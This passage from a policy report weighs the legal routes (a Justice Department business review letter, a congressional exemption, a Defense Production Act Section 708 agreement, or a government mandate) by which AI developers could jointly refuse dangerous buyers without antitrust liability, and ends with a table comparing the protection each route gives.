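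Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer some requests within seven days. A, B and C could describe the safety terms, the auditor's independence and the right of appeal in their request, then change whatever worried the officials. Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey preferred such guidance to an exemption.

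A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs, state governments or the European Commission. A judge may find it persuasive, but the software company could still sue for three times its loss. The department can also change its mind if the facts or the administration change.

Congress could remove the risk of private suits by passing an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies. An exemption only for "safety conversations" would let developers discuss which buyers were dangerous but would not protect an agreement to refuse them.

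Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a narrower exemption. It lets the president's officials approve voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A pledge to keep the most capable hacking models from foreign militaries might qualify, but a general audit requirement for office software almost certainly would not.

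The government can also order the refusals itself. A developer that obeys a valid law has made no agreement with its competitors, so it faces little risk under Section 1. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require audits of the largest developers twice a year and fine them up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress could start from this bill. Its audits concern developers, but a law could set conditions for dangerous customers in the same way.

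Informal government requests give companies much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Developers that jointly refused a buyer after a telephone call from the White House could be in the same position. Even a formal order can be challenged. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the June order against Anthropic's models, and members of both parties demanded that the administration explain the order's legal basis.

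| Route | Who has to act | Protection from federal enforcement | Protection from private suits in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Good in practice, but the department can change its mind | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president's officials and the attorney general | Yes, for actions under the approved plan | Yes, for actions under the approved plan |
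| New exemption | Congress | As much as the wording gives | As much as the wording gives |
| Government mandate | Congress, or an agency with legal authority | Yes, if the order is valid | Yes, if the order is valid |

The best legal route depends on whom the members want to refuse. If they pledge to sell only on safety terms that any buyer can accept, a business review letter is probably worth seeking, because the pledge already has a fair chance under the rule of reason and the Justice Department could point out its weaknesses. A pledge to exclude companies by nationality, or to cut off suspected copyists, needs a statute or an order. Developers that signed such a pledge without either, relying on judges to accept their reasons, would run a large risk of treble damages.
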